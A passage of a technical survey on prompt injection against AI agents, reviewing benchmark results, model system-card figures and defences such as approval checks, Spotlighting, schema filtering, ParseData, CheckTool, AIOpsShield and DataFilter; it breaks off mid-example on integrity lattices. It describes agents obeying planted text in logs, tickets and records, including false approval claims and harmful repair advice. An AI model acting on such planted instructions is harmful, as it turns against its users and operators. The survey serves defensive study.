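Coker's article opens by saying that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable to Tenet's August attacks, and supports this with figures showing that 42% of the Fortune 500 use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company could use either without giving an agent access to its logs, let alone permission to change anything. The cases do disprove the assumption that a field is safe because a reputable system returned it, since one counterexample is enough.

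### How often do such attacks work in a controlled test?

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem for agents that help run computer networks. Each of its 130 scenarios pairs a legitimate request from an operator with a piece of operational text. The text may be a ticket note, a monitoring alert, a chat message, an excerpt from a runbook (a manual of standard procedures), or a log from a firewall, a switch or another service. The agent reads both and chooses one of six simulated tools. Fetching logs is harmless, but changing a device's configuration without approval counts as unsafe. In some scenarios, looking up the network's internal layout is also unsafe.

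Forty scenarios contain no attack. Another 40 contain an obvious attack, such as an instruction to ignore policy, and 40 contain a more plausible one, such as a false claim that a manager or the monitoring system has already approved a change. The plausible attacks resemble agent data injection because they depend on the agent believing something false about the approval. The last ten involve a change that really has been approved, which exposes defences that work by refusing everything.

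Shayoni and colleagues tested three small open models from 2023 and 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table gives the share of attack runs that ended in an unsafe action for each defence. Nearly every defence had 240 attack runs.

| Defence | Obvious attacks | Plausible attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% | 25.6% |
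| Warning repeated after the text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% |
| Markers around the text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| Second model call to judge the action | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Plausible attacks succeeded more often than obvious ones against every defence that relied on a model's judgement. The results also varied widely by model. With markers around the untrusted text, Llama took an unsafe action in 1.25% of attack runs and Qwen in 48.75%, so testing the markers only on Llama would have greatly overstated how well they work on Qwen. Newer and larger models may behave differently from the three tested.

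Banning configuration changes blocked every approved change. It also had no effect on the 12 runs in which the attack sought the network's layout, because the agent needed a different tool for that.

The approval check is ordinary code that runs outside the model. Before a configuration change, it consults a separate record to confirm that the change is approved, the maintenance window is open, and the tool, device and configuration match. It also requires a change request number. The check allowed all 30 runs with approved changes, and the agent still did something useful in 99% of the attack runs. There were no unsafe actions in 240 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends up to 1.58%.

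The benchmark supplies the operational text along with the operator's request, so it doesn't test an agent that fetches a poisoned log and acts on it several steps later. Its scenarios are synthetic, and because it treats each log or ticket as one block of untrusted text, the results can't show whether an attack works better in a user-agent field than in an error message. Shayoni and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers can write the tickets and logs but not the approval record. The zero for the approval check depends on this assumption, because the check would let an attacker's change through if an outsider could alter the record.

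## Can the model itself tell trusted fields from untrusted ones?

Shayoni and colleagues' approval check worked because ordinary code made the decision. Developers usually start with the easier approach of getting the model to treat tool output as untrusted. They can train it to give tool output less authority, or mark the untrusted text so that the model can recognize it.

### Ranking messages by authority

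Many companies train their models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which instruction to follow when two conflict. The developer's system prompt outranks the user's request, which outranks anything in tool output. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), the original paper on this method, compared this training with a system message that stated the order of priority. Training gave much better protection, although in some tests using both worked best. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a newer training dataset for the same purpose.

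*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines the hierarchy formally. Every message has one privilege level, and the levels form a strict order, in which "history" means the earlier conversation:

```
system > user > history > tool
```

A message also has an instruction component, which is the behaviour requested, and a data component, which is content the model should process but not act on. The instruction component of an ordinary email is empty, but an attacker can add a request to share project details, which may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing them. An injection succeeds when the model weighs the request against the system prompt or follows the request instead.

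The level applies to the whole message, so when a mail tool returns a record, the identifier that the service generated and the body that a stranger typed have the same level. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) maps the request formats of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto a similar hierarchy. It keeps a structured tool result at the tool level even if the format carries it inside a user message, and it doesn't assign separate levels to the fields within the result.

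Giving each field its own trust level might not work with current models. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five levels in training, and it is unclear whether they can generalize to more. Separate levels for the system prompt, the user's request, and an email's identifier, sender domain and body would already add up to five.

The hierarchy also ranks only instructions. If a stranger's comment appears to come from a project's maintainer, the false name isn't an instruction, so the hierarchy has no conflict to resolve. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could still be vulnerable to agent data injection.

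Models don't always follow the instruction hierarchy. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can give a lower-priority request more weight than the system instruction it conflicts with, despite training meant to prevent this.

### Marking the untrusted text

Microsoft developed a technique called Spotlighting, which changes outside text before the model reads it. The developer also adds a line to the system prompt telling the model not to obey anything in the changed text. Spotlighting has three modes:

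- Delimiting puts a randomized marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking inserts a special token throughout the text.
- Encoding rewrites the text in a well-known code, which the model can read but which looks nothing like the user's request.

Microsoft calls Spotlighting a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but may not stop them all. Microsoft prefers, where possible, deterministic defences, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. The markers in Shayoni and colleagues' network tests also fit the description of a probabilistic defence, since they worked far better with one model than with another.

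Microsoft's examples mark a document as a single block. A developer could instead mark individual fields, such as the body of an email but not its identifier, but would first need a list of the fields to mark. Spotlighting only passes that list on to the model. Marking the whole record needs no list, but it labels a commenter's numeric user ID as doubtful as the comment, which doesn't help an agent that has to find out which fix the maintainer suggested.

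### Reading a record when nobody is attacking

Both approaches assume that the model can read the record correctly. Kate, Rizk and colleagues tested this without any attacks in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (October 2025). They collected real JSON responses from six online services, covering subjects such as hotel rooms, aircraft seats and company filings. The responses averaged between 24,000 and 74,000 characters, depending on the service. The researchers then wrote 1,298 questions with known answers. Answering some questions required finding a single value, while others required picking out the entries that met a condition or combining values from several entries.

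The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, answered 77% of the questions correctly. Strict scoring explains some of the errors, because it could mark a correct answer wrong for having extra words around it. But even under the most lenient scoring, accuracy stayed well below 90%.

As the JSON grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large. The position of the answer in the list also changed accuracy, by 5% to 75% depending on the model.

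Thirteen of the 15 models did better overall when they wrote a short program to extract the answer than when they read the JSON directly. Every model was more accurate with a program on questions that involved filtering or combining entries, but ten did better by reading directly on questions that asked for a single value. Adding a schema helped all 15 models when they wrote a program, but only seven when they answered directly.

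These errors matter for security because matching a price to its hotel is much like matching a comment to the maintainer who wrote it. A model can credit a stranger's advice to the maintainer by accident, and an attacker can make this mistake more likely by disguising where a field ends. However, Kate and colleagues never asked the models who had written a value. The models they tested are also at least a year old, and newer ones probably read JSON more accurately.

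### The trust region effect

If models could tell which parts of their input to trust, the same attack text should work more often in some places than in others. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put identical attack text in different places and counted how often agents carried it out. Earlier benchmarks, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent (2024), had mostly compared different attack texts.

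The study uses 30 legitimate tasks and 24 attacker goals. The coding tasks combine exercises from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and the tool-use tasks each combine six to eight tasks from AgentDojo. In the workflow tasks, the agent moves between GitHub, the chat service Slack, the wiki Confluence and the issue tracker Jira. The attack text can appear in 36 places, which Guo and colleagues call surfaces. They count only the runs in which the agent read the attack text, so unopened files don't lower the attack success rate.

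GPT-5.4 followed the text 2.6 times as often when it was in a project's documentation (README and TODO files) as when it was in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect because the agent behaves as if some regions of its environment deserve more trust than others. The next table shows how often GPT-5.4 achieved four of the attacker's seven coding goals.

| Attacker's goal | README | TODO | Code files | Data files |
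|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a list of the project's files | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Add code with a database security hole | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write a biased selection program | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

The other three goals never succeeded more than 2% of the time on any of these surfaces, so the average of 2.6 comes almost entirely from the first two. For the biased program, the order reverses, and code files are the most effective place. The model's apparent trust in a file therefore depends partly on the attacker's goal.

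One possible explanation is that documentation often tells its reader to do things, such as install a package. The coding tasks also began by asking the agent to look through the project's documentation. But Guo and colleagues measured only behaviour, and they say explaining it would require studying the models' internal workings.

GPT-4o followed injected text at different rates, even among sources that outsiders write. In the tool-use tasks, it followed text in web pages and reviews 55% to 64% of the time, depending on the group of attack goals, but text in emails only 19% to 36%. A list based on who can write each field would put all three in the same class.

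Agents also differ in which sources they are most vulnerable to. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to text in shared documents and calendar entries. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.6 were all more likely to follow documentation than code or data. Gemini opened the two documentation files in fewer than 5% of its runs, so its results for them are unreliable.

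The differences between models were larger still. This table gives each one's overall attack success rate with the same fixed text.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
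| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

Six of the eight models almost never followed the text in the tool-use tasks, so the detailed results for those tasks come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The low figures were measured with only one fixed text, and an adapted attack, like those in *AutoDojo*, might succeed more often.

### Ignoring an attack is different from recognizing it

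A model might resist planted text because it recognizes the text as an attack, or because it happens to carry on with the task. Guo and colleagues examined how two models responded to failed attacks in the tool-use tasks. Of the failed attacks that GPT-4o read, it ignored 81.3%, refused only 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the remaining 18%. GPT-5.4 ignored 66.8% of the failed attacks and refused 33.2%.

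A refusal is good evidence that the model recognized the injected text as something it shouldn't obey, and it also warns the developer. If the model just ignores the attack, the developer gets no warning and little evidence of why it failed. The model may have recognized the text as untrusted, or it may have found it irrelevant and would have followed it in a different task.

Other results suggest that the task does matter. In the coding tests, attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time when the agent had a single exercise to do and 10.7% when it had four or five. Moving the text within the same surface changed the attack success rate against GPT-4o by up to 12 percentage points, although neither the number of exercises nor the text's position affects who could have written it.

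The study compares files and applications, not the fields of a record. A few of its surfaces are single free-text fields, such as the memo on a bank transfer or the description of a Jira ticket. But it never puts the same text in two fields of one record, so it can't show whether a model is more likely to trust text in a sender's display name than in the body of the same email.

### How robust are newer models?

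Developers of large models now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. Results from the second half of 2026 are much better than earlier ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both in training the model and in these tests, so the results may be less informative about unfamiliar kinds of attack.

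An outside test by the security company Gray Swan gave a higher failure rate. Using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer, the company estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeated attempts are realistic wherever a stranger can create many records.

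Attacks through tool output also remain harder to resist than direct ones. By OpenAI's internal figures, GPT-6 Astra fails on 0.21% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and more often on attacks through tools and outside content.

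Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser. In a Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the outside benchmark for indirect injection. The two companies' Gray Swan figures appear to come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show whose models are safer.

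A model that resists attacks in one setting can still fail in another. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

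In one test, the security vendor Reco used a system prompt to instruct Claude Fable 5 to treat the contents of record fields as data and never follow instructions in them. Reco then planted a false internal note in a sales lead. The model followed the note and looked up a different company's deals, which had nothing to do with the user's request. This is only one example, but it shows that a clear rule about fields in the system prompt isn't always enough, even with a strong 2026 model.

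### Can a model's judgement replace a list of fields?

The best results suggest that some models almost never obey planted text, wherever it appears, so a developer may see little point in working out who can write each field.

However, these tests mainly measure whether planted instructions can redirect an agent. They don't show whether an agent that refuses every instruction in a GitHub comment can also tell whether a maintainer wrote it.

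The record may also lack the information the model needs. If a mail tool leaves out the DMARC result, for example, no model can tell from the record whether a sender address is genuine or an exact forgery. A model may have learned in training that visitors choose their own user agent, but its training won't have covered whether an email-processing program writes to a particular company's account notes. A developer can find that out by checking how the system works.

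A written list also stays the same when the model changes. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 3.1 Pro would have changed which surfaces were most dangerous, but not who could write to them. A developer who relied on the model's behaviour would have to retest every surface after each update, and the results would apply only to the attacks and tasks they had tried.

A robust model still helps, because it may ignore an instruction in a field that the developer wrongly marked as safe. But the developer has to use information about the service to decide which fields are safe, and then enforce that decision in code where possible.

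## How can a schema be used to cut down or clean tool output?

Once a developer knows which fields a stranger can write, ordinary code can use a schema to leave out those fields, reject values that don't fit, or replace values with something harmless before the model reads the record. Free text is difficult to check this way because an attack and a legitimate note can have the same format.

### Four operations on one contact record

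Suppose a company lets its contacts enter their own details in a web form, and a user asks an agent to email Dana an invitation. The contact lookup returns this record:

```json
{
  "contact_id": 3071,
  "name": "Dana Ortiz",
  "email": "dana@example.com",
  "phone": "555-0142",
  "preferred_channel": "email",
  "notes": "Met at the trade fair. Easier to reach in the morning."
}
```

The database assigned the identifier, and Dana chose everything else. A developer can apply four operations to a record like this, ordered here roughly from strongest to weakest.

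The strongest way to use a schema is to drop every field the task doesn't need. An invitation needs only an address, so the code passes on `email` and discards the rest. This removes any attack in the notes field without anyone having to recognize it. But the developer has to know what each task needs, which is easy for an agent that only sends invitations and hard for a general assistant.

The code can also check the type, format and range of the values it keeps. The email has to be formatted as an address, and the preferred channel has to be one of the options on the form's menu. If Dana typed a sentence into the phone field, the code would reject it. She could still enter someone else's email address, though, because a format check doesn't verify who owns it.

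If the task involves free text, the code can replace it with a placeholder such as NOTE-1. The agent can then copy the placeholder into a calendar entry without reading the notes, and the code puts the real text back at the end. Or a second model can read the notes and choose a value from a fixed list, such as "morning", "afternoon" or "no preference". Dana might mislead that model, but at worst it would choose the wrong time of day.

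Rewriting the text is the weakest operation. A model reads the notes, removes anything that looks like an attack and returns the rest. This keeps more of the useful detail, but the agent still receives free text, and its safety depends on a model that Dana's text could also manipulate.

This order is only approximate. A placeholder hides a value completely, while a type check on a field that accepts any string achieves almost nothing.

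### How much can each type carry?

By the log₂ *n* formula given earlier, types differ widely in how much an attacker can fit into them.

| Type of value | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice from eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| Whole number from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One-hour slot in a week of nine-hour days | 63 | 6 bits |
| Text of 100 characters | 95¹⁰⁰ | 657 bits |
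| Text of any length | No limit | No fixed limit |

The figure of 657 bits for 100 characters assumes the 95 printable characters of basic English text. There is no agreed number of bits at which a value becomes dangerous, but developers rarely need one because the gap between 6 and 657 bits is so wide.

JSON's grammar doesn't limit how many digits a number can have, so a whole number without a stated range could be long enough to encode text. A long list of small values could do the same. A schema that relies on types for protection therefore needs a range for every number and a maximum length for every list.

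### Letting only simple types through

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents built on this principle, each with a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text. In the simplest arrangement, the quarantined model can't call tools, and it can pass information to the planner only as whole numbers, decimals, yes/no values and choices from a set of options vetted by the developer. Any list it passes has a small maximum length, so that an attacker can't spell out a message across many items.

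The first agent shops online, where strangers write the product reviews. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The two scores together carry about 7 bits of information per review. The planner sees only the median of each score and the number of reviews, so a single dishonest review among many has little effect.

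The second agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model converts the other person's messages into a list of proposed time slots. It puts details such as the location in a variable that the planner can copy into the calendar but can't read.

The third agent fixes bugs in software, and it needs a longer chain of steps:

1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report and explores a separate copy of the code. It returns the category of bug, the likely size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places, each given as a file number, a first and last line, and a role from a fixed list.
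2. Another model, which hasn't seen the report, uses this information to write three plans for a fix.
3. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. The main agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

Each agent faced one fixed attack text. The table compares ordinary versions of the agents with the protected ones. The utility figures come from runs without an attack.

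| Agent | Model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, protected | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and meeting agents lost no successes, because they needed only a few scores or time slots. The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the bug reports, which often explain in ordinary language what is wrong in a way that categories and line numbers can't.

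The zeros should also hold when an injected command is worded differently, since no text from the attacker reaches the planner. They don't cover false information. A dishonest reviewer may still persuade the quarantined model to score a bad product 10, which is a valid number. Jacob and colleagues treat this deception as a separate problem from prompt injection but acknowledge that it can do harm.

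### ParseData: asking for the answer's format in advance

Designing these schemas took work, and the one for bug fixing needed considerable testing. Yu and colleagues avoid the work by having the model write a small schema for every tool call. Their method, ParseData, has four steps:

1. The agent chooses a tool call. Before seeing any result, the model lists the data it expects, the format of each value and any logical limits on it.
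2. The tool runs and returns its full output.
3. The model receives the output together with the list. It extracts the listed values and writes "None" for any it can't find.
4. The agent receives those values, and the rest of the output never enters its conversation.

To email Dana, the model would specify one value in the format of an email address. The extraction step would leave out the phone number and the notes. Yu and colleagues also give examples of logical limits, such as requiring an age to be between 0 and 120 or a city to exist.

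The model writes its list before it reads the new output, so text planted in that output can't change the list. However, planted text can still mislead the model in step 3, when it reads everything the tool returned. The model also applies the format rules itself, without a separate validator.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, warn that a model extracting data from untrusted text is itself a target for injection, so they recommend checks that don't involve a model wherever possible. A developer could add such a check to ParseData by having ordinary code confirm that the extracted value is an address.

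### CheckTool: testing whether text triggers an action

ParseData doesn't help much when the agent needs a long piece of text. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the expected data is the whole body, including any attack inside it.

For these cases, Yu and colleagues wrote a second module called CheckTool, which gives the tool output to a model and checks whether the model requests a tool call. If the model requests one, CheckTool treats the text as suspicious and can either return an error or ask the model to remove the words that triggered the call. Otherwise, the text passes through unchanged.

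CheckTool tests what the text causes a model to do, so it doesn't need a list of known attack phrases. But a legitimate email can also contain a request, such as one for a copy of a file, and CheckTool may remove it. CheckTool may also miss text that contains only a false claim, because that text may not trigger a tool call.

### What the two modules achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the modules on AgentDojo with three open models (gpt-oss-120b, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B) and three of the benchmark's fixed attack templates. Each cell below shows utility without an attack, then the success rate of the strongest template.

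| Model | No defence | ParseData | CheckTool | ParseData, then CheckTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% / 26.5% | 54.6% / 4.5% | 53.6% / 2.4% | 48.5% / 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% / 22.2% | 38.1% / 1.7% | 33.0% / 2.3% | 28.9% / 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% / 29.8% | 63.9% / 2.0% | 42.3% / 2.1% | 45.4% / 0.1% |

With both modules, in either order, the average attack success rate was between 0% and 0.34%. These averages count runs without an attack as zero. Excluding those runs raises the highest average only to 0.46%.

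When ParseData was run and then CheckTool, gpt-oss-120b failed about a fifth of the tasks it could otherwise complete, and Qwen failed nearly half. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen, which reasons at greater length, more often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed something the task needed.

With ParseData alone, Qwen did better when the extraction step could also see the whole conversation. It completed 72.2% of tasks, and the strongest template succeeded 1.2% of the time. Many developers would prefer this to the combined method's 45.4%. The same change cut Llama's utility from 38.1% to 25.8%, so developers would have to test it with their own model.

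The low attack rates were measured with fixed templates, and Yu and colleagues didn't test attacks written to get past ParseData or CheckTool. They also point out that their method can't stop an attack that supplies a false value in the right format. In their example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's address as the doctor's. The address is well formed and the agent calls only the tool the user wanted, so neither module blocks the attack. AgentDojo mostly tests for unauthorized tool calls, so its scores wouldn't reflect this problem.

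### Manipulated telemetry

Logs are better suited to replacing values, because most entries follow a pattern that the application's developers chose. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that diagnose faults in computer systems by reading telemetry, which includes logs, performance measurements and traces (records of a request's path through the system). The agents then propose a repair or carry it out.

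The attacker in the study had no privileged account or inside knowledge, and got text into the logs by sending requests that caused errors. The text contained a false explanation of a fault and a harmful fix for it.

Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three demonstration applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, each once with GPT-4o and once with GPT-4.1, and three harmful repairs. One repair added a malicious source of software, another replaced a program with an older, vulnerable version, and the third weakened a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

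The agents proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 runs (96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1). A third model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer models may resist better.

The hotel service was the hardest target, at 82%. An outsider could get text into its telemetry only as part of a URL, and URL encoding garbled the wording.

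Ordinary injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions, failed every time against the configuration the researchers considered easiest to attack. In about half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious. The false explanations worked because they resembled the findings the agent was looking for. Two tools designed to detect injections, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, caught none of these explanations, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%.

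### A sanitizer built from the structure of the logs

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, doesn't try to recognize attacks. It finds the values that outsiders can write and replaces them with placeholders.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender sends many requests to their own application with a unique, harmless marker in every value an outsider could set, then searches the telemetry for the marker. If it appears in a field, an outsider can write to that field. This test can find fields that a developer reading the documentation would miss.

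AIOpsShield then builds a template for each affected type of entry. For a JSON entry, a program derives a schema. For a line of text, a language model writes a search pattern that separates the fixed wording from the values. One log entry from the social network contained a time, an error code, the type of error and a username. The marker appeared only in the username, so AIOpsShield marked only that value as untrusted. The model that writes the patterns is never given text from real outsiders, so an attacker can't influence it.

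When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each untrusted value with a label and a number, such as "User#12". The same value always receives the same placeholder, so the agent can still tell when one user caused fifty errors. Human investigators keep access to the original logs.

The researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, and none succeeded. The sanitizer replaces the value whatever it contains, so rewording the attack wouldn't help. An attacker would have to find a field that the setup missed or an entry that doesn't fit its template.

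The search for the marker covers only the parts of the application that the test requests reach, and Pasquini and colleagues advise checking the generated patterns by hand. A developer would also have to repeat the search whenever an update changes what the application logs. The marker reveals only text that the application copies. If an AI tool paraphrases an error report, as Sentry's Seer did, the marker may disappear even though the outsider still influences the output.

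To measure how much AIOpsShield hinders diagnosis when there is no attack, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of 12 fault scenarios. It solved 18 of the 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 with it. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the agent never solved five of the scenarios with or without it, and all 12 involved either a misconfigured network port or a missing database user. Diagnosing those faults doesn't require an outsider's exact words, but a crash caused by an unusual character in a username might be impossible to explain if the agent sees only "User#12".

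The same limit applies to the products attacked in 2025 and 2026. Replacing the user-agent value with a placeholder would probably have stopped the attack through Cloudflare's firewall log with little loss of useful information. But Sentry's customers want a coding agent to read the error message, which is where the attackers put their text.

### Rewriting the text that remains

When the agent needs the text itself, the remaining option is to clean it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small model to copy text while leaving out injected instructions. They inserted simulated attacks into 19,000 ordinary examples and trained the model to return the original text.

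Running DataFilter's filter on a whole JSON record sometimes produced invalid JSON, so DataFilter parses the record first, cleans each key and value separately, and then rebuilds the structure. Keys need cleaning too because outsiders can choose some of them, as they did in the attack on Sentry.

An early version of the filter, which didn't take the user's request as input, stopped every AgentDojo attack by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless items such as an emailed to-do list. The final version also takes the request as input, so it can keep instructions relevant to the task. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, no fixed attack succeeded more than 1.2% of the time, and utility fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

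Wang and colleagues also tested DataFilter against a language model that had information about the defence and repeatedly revised its attacks. The attack success rate rose to 83%, compared with 100% without the defence. A real-world attacker may know less about the system.

### Firewalls on both sides of the tool

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested an even simpler arrangement that requires no training. They put one model before the tool and another after it, and called both firewalls.

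The tool-input firewall, or Minimizer, removes private information from a tool call if the user's task doesn't require it. For example, if an agent tried to include Dana's phone number in an email to someone else, the Minimizer should take it out. The tool-output firewall, or Sanitizer, takes the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injection.

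These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

The Sanitizer alone reduced successful attacks to zero, and adding the Minimizer only made the agent less useful. The Minimizer mainly stopped attempts to steal data, but it sometimes removed details that the task required. The researchers looked at nine tasks on which utility fell with the Sanitizer and blamed it for only two. In the other seven, the necessary information was still there, but the agent made a mistake.

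The Sanitizer reduced attack success to 0.3% or less with GPT-4o on two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and τ-bench. On a fourth, Agent Security Bench, it reduced attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%.

### Were the benchmarks too easy?

Bhagwatkar and colleagues take the almost perfect scores of such a simple defence as evidence that the benchmarks need to be harder, not that they have solved the problem.

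They also found errors in how the benchmarks measure success. In some AgentDojo tasks, the attack text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Some of the scoring is also too strict. In one task, the agent must send someone a summary, and the scoring code requires that person's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the correct summary plus an extra message fails. Correcting these problems raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% without any change to the agent. Published figures for utility under attack, including those for other defences, may therefore be too low.

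The errors in Agent Security Bench were more serious. The benchmark adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even if the agent didn't choose them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate against an undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. An agent can also get a perfect utility score by calling every tool. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility at all, so a defence that deleted all tool output would look excellent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend against using either benchmark's figures in future work, and they released a corrected version of AgentDojo.

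They also tested their own Sanitizer with stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. The benchmark's existing attack never succeeded. Texts that relied on deception rather than obvious commands succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and adding attacks from a model that adapted them to the defence raised the total to 30%. PromptArmor, another defence that uses a model to find and remove injections, let 75.5% through.

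DataFilter and the Sanitizer looked nearly perfect until an attacker adapted to them. ParseData and CheckTool also rely on a model reading the attacker's text, so their attack success rates of under 1% would probably rise against an adaptive attacker. The type restrictions and AIOpsShield's placeholders depend much less on a model's judgement during an attack, so they are worth using wherever the task allows.

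### Tasks that need the text itself

These methods are meant to remove text that many common requests depend on, such as requests to summarize emails, answer customers' questions or find out what a bug report describes.

A placeholder can still work if the agent only has to move the text or show it to the user. Jacob and colleagues describe an email assistant in which a quarantined model writes a summary that the user reads but the planner never sees. This protects the agent's later actions but not the user, because the summary could still contain a phishing link, as Tenable showed with Google's log assistant.

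The harder tasks are those in which the text determines what the agent does next. Converting the text to simple types reduced the bug-fixing agent's successes by a third, but leaving it as text means relying on a filter that an attacker may be able to fool.

In some tasks, the data an agent needs consists of instructions. For example, a user may ask an agent to work through a to-do list that a colleague sent by email. CheckTool would detect that almost every item triggers an action, and DataFilter could only predict which items the user wants done. A legitimate item and a planted one could have the same type, format and wording, and differ only in who wrote them. None of these methods passes that information to the agent.

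## How are fields labelled and tracked through an agent's run?

Integrity labels record who could have written each value. If an agent summarizes a stranger's email or copies an address out of it, the summary and the address must also be labelled as coming from the stranger. Taint tracking carries labels from data to everything computed from it, so that ordinary code can check them before the agent acts.

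### Lattices and joins

The theory comes from research on keeping secrets in shared computers. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning pointed out that most access controls restrict who can open a file but not where its contents go afterwards, so a program with permission to read a secret file could copy the contents into a public one. Denning's model gives every piece of stored data a security class, specifies which classes can flow into which others, and has a rule for combining two classes.

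Denning showed that, under a few reasonable assumptions, these parts form a lattice. A lattice of labels has an ordering, written *x* ⊑ *y* when *y* is at least as restrictive as *x*. Any two labels have a join, written *x* ⊔ *y*, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels. The ordering must be transitive, so if data can flow from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c*, it must be able to flow from *a* to *c*. Otherwise a program could get around a ban on copying data from *a* to *c* by copying it through *b*.

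The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. U is higher because the ordering ranks labels by how much they restrict the data's use. A tool that accepts untrusted data will also accept trusted data, but one that accepts trusted data may reject untrusted data.

These are three examples of joins:

```
Trusted and untrusted:   T ⊔ U = U
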